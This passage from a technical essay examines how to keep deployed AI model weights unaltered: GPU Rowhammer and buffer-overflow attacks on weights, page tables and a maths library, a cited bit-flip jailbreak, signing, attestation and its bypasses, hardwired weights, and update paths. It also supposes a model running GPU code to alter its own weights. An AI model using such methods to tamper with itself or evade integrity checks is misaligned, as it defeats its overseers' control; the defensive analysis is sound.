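The researchers then examined two defences that GPUs do have: secret values on the stack and address randomisation. An overflow is likely to overwrite the secret values, so a program can detect it by checking whether they have changed. NVIDIA's compiler left these values out of some vulnerable functions, and when a check failed, the CPU program kept running. Both defences choose new random values only when the program starts, so an attacker may be able to leak them or guess them through repeated attempts. Guo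 and colleagues had also found that the library containing their gadgets loaded at a fixed address even with full randomisation switched on.

Adding W^X to GPUs would thus leave them roughly as exposed to code-reuse attacks as CPUs were in 2007, when Shacham showed that unchanged library code was enough for arbitrary computation. It would still be worth adding, because without it an attacker can write and run new code and doesn't need gadgets.

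Neither team tested NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell generations, so these experiments do not show whether its newest data-centre GPUs have the protection. Roels and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that current hardware did not support W^X, but their card was from the Turing generation, introduced in 2018. NVIDIA could protect code from modification with a driver update that sets the existing read-only bit. Making data non-executable would be harder, because the page table format that Guo and colleagues examined has no bit for it. Anyone planning a lock would have to test the exact GPU and driver they intend to use.

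### Changing memory without writing to it

Page permissions control which reads and writes a program may perform, but they don't protect memory chips from physical disturbance. These chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there, even if the program has no permission to write to those neighbouring rows.

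Researchers had studied Rowhammer on CPUs for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The attack flipped eight bits across four memory banks, which are sections of each memory chip. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, and the victim's weights had to be stored at one of the few vulnerable locations.

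A single bit flip reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56 and 80 percentage points. *GPUBreach* reports that these models normally score between 57 and 80 percent, so the flip left them with almost no accuracy.

The reason is the way computers store fractional numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a whole number e, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number f. Apart from a few special cases, its value is

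(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, s and f are both 0 and e is 14, because 2^(14 − 15) = 2⁻¹ = 0.5. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes

2^(30 − 15) = 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. When the network multiplies this weight by an input of 0.1, it gets 3,276.8 instead of 0.05. It then adds this product to many much smaller ones, so the product dominates the sum that passes to the next layer.

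The flips in *GPUHammer* did so much damage because they hit the top exponent bit. Other bits matter far less. Flipping the last fraction bit, for example, would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would probably make no noticeable difference.

An attacker may also want to change a model's behavior without breaking it. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak*, which used bit flips to jailbreak large language models, making them comply with requests they had been trained to refuse. According to its title, this took no more than 25 flips. Changes this small might leave a model's ordinary answers intact, so an operator who checks only for a fall in accuracy could miss them.

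### From bit flips to page tables

Three studies in 2026 used Rowhammer to flip bits in the GPU's page tables. An attacker who controls the page tables can choose what to write and where, which gives far more control than flipping bits in the weights.

The GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, where they are as exposed to Rowhammer as any other data. Each entry contains the number of a physical page. If one bit of that number flips, the address leads to a different page, which is a change to m(a) in the notation used above. If the new page contains page tables, the attacker's program can edit them with ordinary writes. It can then make its own addresses lead to any part of GPU memory, including another program's weights.

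This is a serious problem for a lock that depends on the read-only bit, because the bit is also stored in the page table. An attacker who can edit the tables can clear the bit or create a second, writable mapping of the same weights.

Hu, Brown and colleagues (*GDDRHammer*) tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations to learn how widespread the weakness was, and found that nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable. Their improved techniques produced an average of 129 bit flips per bank, about 64 times as many as in the first study. They then used a flip in a page table to read and write all of the GPU's memory and all of the host's memory.

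A second team, which included Guo and Zhang from the 2024 study, developed GeForge. GeForge attacks the page directory, the level above the page tables. Tom's Hardware reports that the team produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000.

These two attacks could take over the host only if its IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of host memory a device can access. It is off by default in the machine's start-up settings (Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*).

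The third study, *GPUBreach*, got past the IOMMU. Lin, Yan and colleagues found 34 flips in six banks of an RTX A6000, nine of which were suitable for attacking page tables. Once they had found a suitable flip, they gained control of the GPU's memory in less than 20 seconds. With the IOMMU on, the GPU could reach only the driver's buffers in host memory. But the driver accepted many values in those buffers without checking them, because only trusted parts of the GPU were supposed to write there. By supplying false values, the researchers corrupted the kernel's memory and gained full administrator rights. An ordinary GPU program thus took over the whole machine through the driver, which would also have to enforce any lock on the weights.

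### One branch in a maths library

Lin, Yan and colleagues also used their access to change inference code without changing the weights. They targeted cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which many AI programs use. They disabled a single branch instruction in the copy in GPU memory. A branch instruction chooses between two paths through the code.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with one branch disabled |
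|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.10% |

The models kept producing valid answers, and their running times changed by less than 7 percent. Most branches would not have had this effect. The library contained more than 5,400 candidates, and a day of random trials found none that damaged every model, so the researchers needed a systematic search.

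An operator who compared the weights with the originals would have found no difference. Lin and colleagues consider the attack stealthier than changing weights, partly because users can't inspect the code running on the GPU. A lock would have to cover the maths library as well as the model to keep the computation unchanged.

### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA responded to the first GPU attack by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory system find and repair errors. On the GDDR6 workstation cards, each 16 bytes of data appear to get one extra byte, which is enough to correct one wrong bit or detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the GPU flips a correct bit and continues with wrong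 data.

The extra bytes take up 6.25 percent of the memory, and ECC can slow a GPU down by as much as 10 percent, so GDDR6 cards usually come with it switched off. *GPUBreach* found two cloud companies offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. All four attacks described so far assumed that ECC was off. ECC was an effective defence while bit flips were rare, because two were unlikely to occur in the same 16 bytes.

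In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) made bit flips much more common. With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. Across four banks on each card, they found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes and two where three bits flipped.

They then switched ECC on in an RTX A6000. Over several days, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one that it corrected wrongly without detecting the mistake. Each detected error shuts the GPU down until someone resets it, so an attacker could disable the card about once an hour. Programs could still use the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds before the shutdown, which was long enough to take control of the host if its IOMMU was off. The undetected error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

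| Study | Cards on which bits flipped | Flips reported | What the attackers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Model weights |
| *GDDRHammer* | RTX A6000 | 129 per bank on average | Page tables, then host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Page directory, then host memory |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | 34 in six banks | Page tables, then a maths library and host memory |
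| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte | Page tables, then host memory, with ECC on |

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised the advice. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but as a partial defence, alongside the IOMMU. It also advises operators to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and to review who shares their GPUs. A driver update alone will not fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

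Permanent remedies would need changes to hardware or to the way GPUs protect their page tables. Memory chips could count how often each row is accessed and refresh neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The GPU could also store a cryptographic code with each page table entry and reject any entry that no longer matches. *GPUBreach* recommends this defence against the attack it describes. The same method could in principle protect weights, although checking billions of them on every pass might be slow.

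### Which AI servers are exposed

The cards in these experiments are mostly workstation models, while the largest AI models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as the H100. Those use a different type of memory, HBM, which stacks chips on top of each other. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues tried their attack on an A30, a data-centre card with HBM2, and saw no bit flips. They also saw none on a GeForce RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X, or on several GDDR6 cards, including the A10, L4 and L40.

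This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such cards are safe. The researchers suggest that the cards may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome. Other researchers have already flipped bits in HBM2 chips on laboratory test equipment, so the memory type is not immune. Caution is also warranted because ECC stopped every known GPU attack until one team found a way to flip many more bits.

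### People and models as attackers

People carry out all of these attacks. In the Rowhammer studies, the attacker already has permission to run programs on the GPU. In the buffer-overflow studies, the attacker is a remote user, and the serving program must have a suitable flaw. None of the studies tests whether a model could alter its own loaded weights.

A model acts only through its tools, so it would have the access that the Rowhammer attacks require only if those tools let it run GPU programs on the card that holds its own weights. It would still need a vulnerable card and a working attack, but models such as Mythos Preview have already written exploits for other kinds of flaw.

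An operator can remove that access by running the agent's programs on different machines from those that serve the model. This also protects against human customers who rent time on a shared GPU. It doesn't protect against an intruder who gets into the serving machine by another route, so the operator would still need to protect the GPU's page tables and find flaws in the inference code.

Resetting the GPU and loading clean files would undo changes made only in GPU memory. But several of these attacks give the attacker administrator rights on the host, which are enough to rewrite the files too.

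## Signatures, attestation, weights fixed in silicon, and the update path

An operator who restarts a server after a break-in needs to know whether the files on its disk still match the developers' release. File permissions can't guarantee this, because an intruder with administrator rights can override them. The alternatives range from a signature on the model's files to weights that exist only in a chip's wiring.

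### Signed model files

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. New Jersey's voting machines used a simple checksum that could be matched by a different file, so a substitute chip could pass the check.

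A hash is useful only to someone who has a trustworthy copy of the correct value. An intruder who can replace the weights can often replace a hash stored next to them. Developers can guard against this with a digital signature, which they create with a private key that only they hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to do this for AI models. The signing program hashes every file, puts the names and hashes in a list M called a manifest, and signs the whole list:

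M = (name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …

S = Sign(private key, M).

The list can include the weights, configuration files, and the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation describes a library that does this work and can also hash a large file in separate pieces.

To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

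A valid signature shows who approved the files and that nobody has changed them since. It is no evidence that the model behaves well, because developers can sign a model with a flaw they haven't found.

The check also applies only to the moment when it runs. If it succeeds at time t₀, then

H(file at t₀) = the signed value.

Checking the signature on a weight file does not show that the weights in GPU memory are unchanged at a later time t. The file could even change between the check and the loading, unless the program hashes the same copy that it sends to the GPU. The buffer-overflow and Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory did not change the files on disk, so the signatures on those files would still have been valid.

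An operator could repeat the check on the weights in GPU memory. A model with 13 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 26 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 can read its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights takes about eight milliseconds, and computing the hash takes longer. Checking once a minute would be practical, but checking for every token would slow generation considerably. An intruder could still change the weights and restore them between checks, or take over the checking program and make it report a match.

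### Attestation, step by step

A check is more trustworthy if an intruder on the host machine can't interfere with it. Confidential computing runs software inside a boundary that the hardware enforces, even against the machine's administrator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a recent version for AI servers. The CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and the host can't read or alter that memory. The hardware also encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs.

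This prevents the host's kernel and administrators from writing to the weights. The serving program, the GPU routines and the GPU driver can still write to them, because they run inside the boundary.

Attestation lets someone elsewhere find out what is running there. NVIDIA has published few details of its system, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it on an H100 by intercepting messages between components and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. A typical exchange goes like this:

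1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the GPU can use it.
2. At start-up, another small processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware before running it.
3. The CPU hashes the virtual machine's software as it launches. Security engineers call such a hash a measurement. The GPU records measurements of its own firmware and settings.
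4. A verifier sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
5. The CPU and the GPU each return a signed report containing their measurements. The GPU signs with a key that derives from its built-in identity.
6. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the measurements match the expected values. It can then release a secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

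The weights are data, and the virtual machine may load them long after it launches. The reports therefore cover them only if they are part of the measured software image or if the measured software checks their signature as it loads them.

Like a signature check, a launch measurement covers the code only at the moment it is made, so it would stay correct during a later return-oriented attack on the approved code.

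### Limits of the hardware

The GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine that controls it. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who compromises this machine effectively undermines that protection, and they cite a series of flaws that others have found in Intel's and AMD's CPU technologies. The design also does not guarantee availability, since whoever controls the host can shut the service down.

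Large models run on several GPUs at once, which creates a further gap in attestation. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested confidential computing on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, connected by a network of switches that the host machine manages. A customer could verify the virtual machine and the GPUs' confidential mode, but the attestation reports did not cover the software that manages the switches or the tables that route traffic between GPUs.

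GPU memory is less protected than CPU memory. Yin and Wang explain that the GPU uses access controls to block outside access to its protected memory but does not encrypt the contents. Access controls would not by themselves detect a Rowhammer bit flip.

A more direct attack steals the keys that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek describes one such attack, TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted these keys by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. An attacker with such a key could run an AI job with no protection while the verifier continued to receive valid reports. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access are outside the threat model for their products. That exclusion may be acceptable for a company that guards its own data centre, but it is a much bigger problem for one that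 sends its weights to a customer's building.

Confidential mode slows computation inside the GPU only slightly. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8 percent of normal speed on a B300. Serving a language model was 13 to 27 percent slower, mainly because data moved more slowly between the CPU and the GPU. Loading one large model took 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds after the researchers rewrote the loader. Most of their B300 results come from single runs, so the small differences are less reliable than the large ones.

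### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is a production service that combines signing and attestation with strict limits on what code may run. It handles requests too demanding for the models on Apple's phones and computers. Its main purpose is to keep users' data private, even from Apple's own staff, which requires tight control over the software on each server.

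Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a server that can run only the programs on a list Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list, and nothing can change it while the server is running. The server is also stricter than plain W^X because it can't create the kind of memory that just-in-time compilers need, so no software can compile or inject new code at runtime.

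The model's files have the same integrity protection as the operating system's files. On a Mac, that protection checks data against signed hashes whenever the system reads it from disk, not only at start-up. A copy already in memory needs other protection.

Apple's servers also have no remote shell, debugging mode or general-purpose logging, which administrators normally use to work on a running server. To make code reuse harder, Apple uses pointer authentication and wrote the software that first handles requests in Swift, a memory-safe language. Each restart destroys the keys to the server's data storage, so nothing written there survives.

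Apple publishes the measurements of all the code in a public log that allows additions but no undetected deletions. As the final control, a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple also publishes the software itself so outside researchers can look for flaws. It does so within 90 days of the software's appearance in the log, or when the relevant update becomes available, if that is sooner.

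Some data can still change on a running server. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, includes an appendix on services whose configuration an administrator can update at runtime. A data-only attack could target these settings, depending on what they control.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone there. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections that summer. Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever the servers are.

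### Releasing weights only to approved software

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who want to run a model on a customer's machines without handing over readable weights. The developer sends the encrypted weights and a signed policy that lists the approved serving software and hardware. A separate service, the key broker, holds the decryption key and releases it only if an attestation exchange like the one above shows that the measurements are on the approved list.

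The broker also encrypts the key so that only the software that supplied the report can read it. Otherwise, an unapproved machine could forward another machine's valid report and obtain the key. The permission expires unless the software renews it, and software that fails to renew must stop serving and erase its key.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, points out that the public demonstration is much more limited. It runs in a single ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. They can show that the protocol's logic works, but not that any real machine protects the weights.

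OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes a run of this demonstration in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. Siddique acknowledges that an approved measurement does not mean the software is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports weights, it still has that function after attestation.

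Physical attacks matter more here than in Apple's service, because the customer controls the building. The broker cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key extracted from the hardware.

### Secret weights and unaltered weights

The Weight Custody Manifest mainly protects confidentiality by keeping unauthorized people from reading the weights. A lock on a deployed model is meant to protect integrity by keeping the weights as their developers released them. A model can have either property without the other. For example, anyone can read a published model, but its signature still reveals any change to the files. The Rowhammer attackers changed weights without needing to read them.

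Even encryption may not prevent changes. In a simple stream cipher, the computer combines each bit of the weights w with a bit of a secret key stream k. It uses the exclusive-or operation, ⊕, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The encrypted data are

c = w ⊕ k.

If an attacker flips some bits of c, represented by d, the recipient decrypts

(c ⊕ d) ⊕ k = w ⊕ d.

The same bits have flipped in the weights, although the attacker never learned w or k. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a code that reveals any change, and engineers should use it wherever encrypted weights are sent or stored.

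Researchers and security advisers have concentrated on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviews 71 papers on models that run on users' own devices. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with stealing the model or other intellectual property, but half of the proposed defences did. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting deployed weights to protect their confidentiality and integrity, yet the threats it lists for its encryption controls are all forms of theft. An operator who follows such advice could leave weights easy to alter even if they are hard to steal.

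### Weights built into a chip

The methods described so far all keep the weights in writable memory. Taalas, a company in Toronto, instead builds them into a chip's circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. An intruder who controls the software around the chip cannot rewrite those weights, because the chip has no instruction for doing so.

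The chip also hardwires part of what inference code normally does. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas builds both the weights and the route that data takes through the model into the transistors. An attack like the one on NVIDIA's maths library, which disabled a single branch instruction, would have fewer instructions to target.

Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, announced the HC1 chip in *The path to ubiquitous AI* and gave its speed as 17,000 tokens per second per user, nearly ten times the previous best. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas stored each weight in only three or six bits, which made the answers somewhat worse. The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 (heise online, *AI inference cast in silicon*), which dates from mid-2024. In August 2026, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and said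 it plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026).

Researchers have designed other chips on the same principle, mainly to save the energy and time ordinary chips use to fetch weights from memory. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts small Llama models in read-only memory. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a set of 16 chips for gpt-oss 120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times the size of Taalas's. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a chip with no writable memory that would plug into an ordinary computer.

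| Design | Model | Reported tokens per second | What stays writable | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 per user | Context and adapters | Working chip |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B or Llama 3 8B | Up to 31,800 or 24,100 | Cached context, adapters and intermediate values | Simulated design |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss 120B | 249,960 in total | A buffer for attention data | Simulated design |
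| Li | Llama 2 7B | 10 to 20 with a laptop's CPU | Cached context and all software on the computer | Simulated design and a small prototype |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because the tests used different conditions and most of the chips do not exist yet.

Li's design has the most thoroughly fixed chip but leaves much of the computation outside it. The chip multiplies its input by the built-in weights. The host computer stores the keys and values, calculates how much each earlier token counts, and picks the next token. An intruder on the host could change any of these steps, and the machine as a whole would then no longer compute the developers' function f, even though the weights were unaltered and the chip still multiplied correctly.

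Building weights into a chip does not make them fully secret. Li estimates that extracting a model from such a chip would take equipment costing more than $50,000, compared with about $2,000 for copying it from software.

### Small adapters on fixed weights

A chip that can run only one unchangeable model is hard to sell, so several of these designs include low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a particular task. Taalas and the ROMA design both support them. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines them with a read-only model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and keeps the cached context in writable memory on the same chip. *TOM* (2026) proposes keeping adapters in writable memory beside a similar read-only model. Liu and colleagues leave adapters for future work.

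If W is a matrix of fixed weights, an adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, and the layer computes

y = Wx + A(Bx) = (W + AB)x.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 columns in A and 16 rows in B, which makes 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many as in W.

Even a small adapter can strongly affect the output. If the chip contains a weight of 2 and the adapter adds −2, the wiring is unchanged, but the layer acts as if the weight were 0. An adapter of rank r cannot set every weight independently, but it can make the layer produce any chosen outputs for up to r linearly independent inputs. Anyone who can write to the adapter can therefore change the model's behaviour substantially without altering the chip.

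An operator who wants the model to stay the same would have to sign and lock the adapters too, or leave them out.

### The authorised writer

Developers find flaws after release, and correcting them means replacing weights or code. Any system that allows this has an update path, the authorised route for new weights or code, and someone who controls it. Apple controls the path in Private Cloud Compute. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the developer and the organisation that holds the key both sign the policy.

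Signature checks can't stop a harmful change made through the authorised update process. If an attacker steals the signing key or slips a change into the software before the developers sign it, every server will accept the altered version. An attacker might also reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the system blocks downgrades. The AI system itself could introduce a harmful change if the company gives it access to the signing process or lets it help write the next version without careful review.

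Requiring two signatures makes this harder. If an attacker has a one percent chance of obtaining each key, and the two chances are independent, the chance of obtaining both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. The chances are not independent if both keys are in the same building or the same people guard them. A public log gives a different kind of protection. It would not stop Apple from approving harmful software, but it would leave a permanent record that outsiders could find.

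Hard-wired models also have an update path, through the factory. Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into a chip. Liu and colleagues estimate that their first set of chips would cost $184 million to produce and that a later version with new weights would cost $44.3 million. An attacker could not send such an update over a network. But someone who altered the design before manufacture would permanently change every chip, and replacing the chips would be the only complete remedy. As with the voting machine's read-only memory, a person with access to the hardware could also swap a chip by hand.

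### Being able to repair a model

An operator has to weigh the harm from flaws it cannot repair against the harm from updates it did not want. Let p be the probability that a serious flaw appears after release. Let D be the damage the flaw would do if nobody could update the model, and d the smaller damage if somebody could. Let q be the probability that an attacker misuses the update path, and H the damage that would follow. On these terms alone, the update path is worth having if

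p(D − d) > qH.

Nobody has good figures for a frontier model, but the inequality shows what would shift the decision. Stronger signing rules reduce q and make updates more attractive. A new, little-tested model has a larger p, which also favours updates. A small model that has done one narrow job for years is a better candidate for silicon.

An operator can also reduce D without letting anyone rewrite the model, by keeping the power to switch it off. The Weight Custody Manifest partly separates these two powers. If a broker stops renewing its permission, compliant software stops serving the model, but this power does not let the broker change the weights. A fixed model with a reliable off switch avoids the worst case, a dangerous model that nobody can correct or stop, although users lose the service until a replacement is ready.

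### Rules on tampering and on changing models

From 1 January 2027, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large frontier AI developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Developers must control who can change a model, but the Act does not require them to give up their own power to change it.

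The European Union's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, also covers authorised changes. A provider of a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job, must have it assessed before putting it on the market and again if it is substantially modified. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider of such a system must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

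The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In 2019 it distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones, which change as they learn from use. Its usual rules suited locked algorithms, because a significant change could require a new review. In 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

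In 2019, the FDA defined a locked algorithm as one that does not change with use and gives the same result each time it receives the same input. A language model in read-only silicon can meet the first condition and fail the second, because the software that picks each token may do so at random.

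## How input changes what fixed weights do

A language model can meet both of the FDA's conditions for a locked algorithm if its weights never change and the inference code always picks the most probable token. The same input then always gives the same output. But a different input can give a very different output, and much of the input comes from people other than the developers.

To show this, write the weights as a separate argument of the function f:

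y = f(w, c),

where w is the weights, c the context and y the output. Locking the weights sets w to a single value, w₀, and leaves a function of the context alone:

g(c) = f(w₀, c).

The lock does not restrict c. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of them, so they have to assume that the model will behave similarly on similar contexts. This assumption usually holds, but an attacker can search for contexts where it fails.

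### A fixed machine can run changeable programs

A common objection to unchangeable code is that fixed code with writable storage can act as an interpreter, a program that reads another program as data and carries out its steps. The interpreter's code can be in sealed pages while it runs a newly written script. W^X does not prevent this, because the processor never executes the script's bytes. A browser runs JavaScript this way when its just-in-time compiler is turned off, though more slowly than with the compiler on.

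Suppose a simple machine stores a number and a list of letters, and follows two permanent rules. It doubles the number when it reads D and adds one when it reads I. Starting from 5, the list DI gives 11 and ID gives 12. Someone who can write the list can choose the calculation without changing either rule.

In the notation above, split the context into a part p that acts as the program and a part x that the program works on. Then

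f(w₀, p, x) = gₚ(x),

and each choice of p gives a different function of x.

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, keeps program and data apart. Its head reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules that nothing on the tape can alter. But some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine whose rules are written on the tape. Those written rules are as easy to change as any other data, even though the universal machine's own rules stay fixed.

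The objection depends on two conditions. Someone who wants to change the machine's behaviour must be able to write to its storage, which is easy with a language model because users and documents supply its context. The fixed machine must also behave in enough different ways depending on what is stored. A thermostat with fixed rules doesn't meet the second condition, because changing its temperature setting only changes the temperature at which it switches.

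### Context as a change of weights

Language models meet the second condition far better than a thermostat does. Comparing the effect of context with the effect of editing weights is one way to see this. A model is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from different tokens, using the weighted average described earlier, and a small network processes the result. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a token x alone, and A(C, x) its output for x with a context C. The first layer of the small network multiplies the attention layer's output by a weight matrix W.

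Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding the context has the same effect on the block's output as leaving it out and adding a matrix D to W:

D = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Since A(x)ᵀA(x) = ‖A(x)‖², the proof of this simple case takes one line:

(W + D)A(x) = WA(x) + W(A(C, x) − A(x)) = WA(C, x).

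For example, let W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], where each inner bracket is a row, and let A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1).

1. With the context, the layer gives W(1, 1) = (3, 7). Without it, the layer would give W(1, 0) = (1, 3).
2. The context changes the attention output by (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), and W(0, 1) = (2, 4).
3. Multiplying the column (2, 4) by the row (1, 0) and dividing by ‖(1, 0)‖² = 1 gives D = [[2, 0], [4, 0]].
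4. The changed weights are W + D = [[3, 2], [7, 4]], and (W + D)(1, 0) = (3, 7), the same result as with the context.

D has rank one, so it is equivalent to the smallest kind of low-rank adapter. Even if an operator built W into silicon and allowed no adapters, the layer would still act for this token as if someone had added one. Dherin and colleagues point out that other researchers have changed facts in a language model by adding similar rank-one matrices to its weights.

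The result requires A(x) to be nonzero. The hardware never computes D, so the stored weights stay the same and their hash still matches.

D also depends on the token. Suppose a second token z has A(z) = (0, 1) and A(C, z) = (1, 1). With the context, the layer should again give (3, 7). But the D from the first token gives (W + D)(0, 1) = (2, 4), which is the layer's output without the context. The second token needs a different matrix, [[0, 1], [0, 3]], so in general no single edit to the weights reproduces the effect of a context exactly for every token.

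Someone who can edit weights can choose any D, while someone who writes a context is limited to the changes the attention layer can produce. The formula also holds for a network with random weights, so it does not show that a context teaches the model anything useful.

The evidence on usefulness comes from experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to infer a linear function from examples. In a ten-layer network, the two calculations agreed to within about a millionth. Dherin and colleagues also found that putting examples in the context reduced the error in a similar way to training the weights on them. For a one-layer network, they could approximate a whole context with one fixed edit, which became more accurate as they fitted it to more tokens.

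Innocenti and Achour's *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the original theorem to every token position, later blocks and the normalisation steps that real models use. Their proof covers one step of token generation, and they too tested it only on linear functions. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modelled on Google's Gemma, provided certain intermediate values are not zero.

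*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can imitate any network from a certain class when that network's weights are written into the prompt. *DeepThink* (2026) reviews similar results, including proofs that fixed models can approximate any algorithm from a chosen finite library. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training has produced them in any commercial model.

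### Frozen models as universal computers

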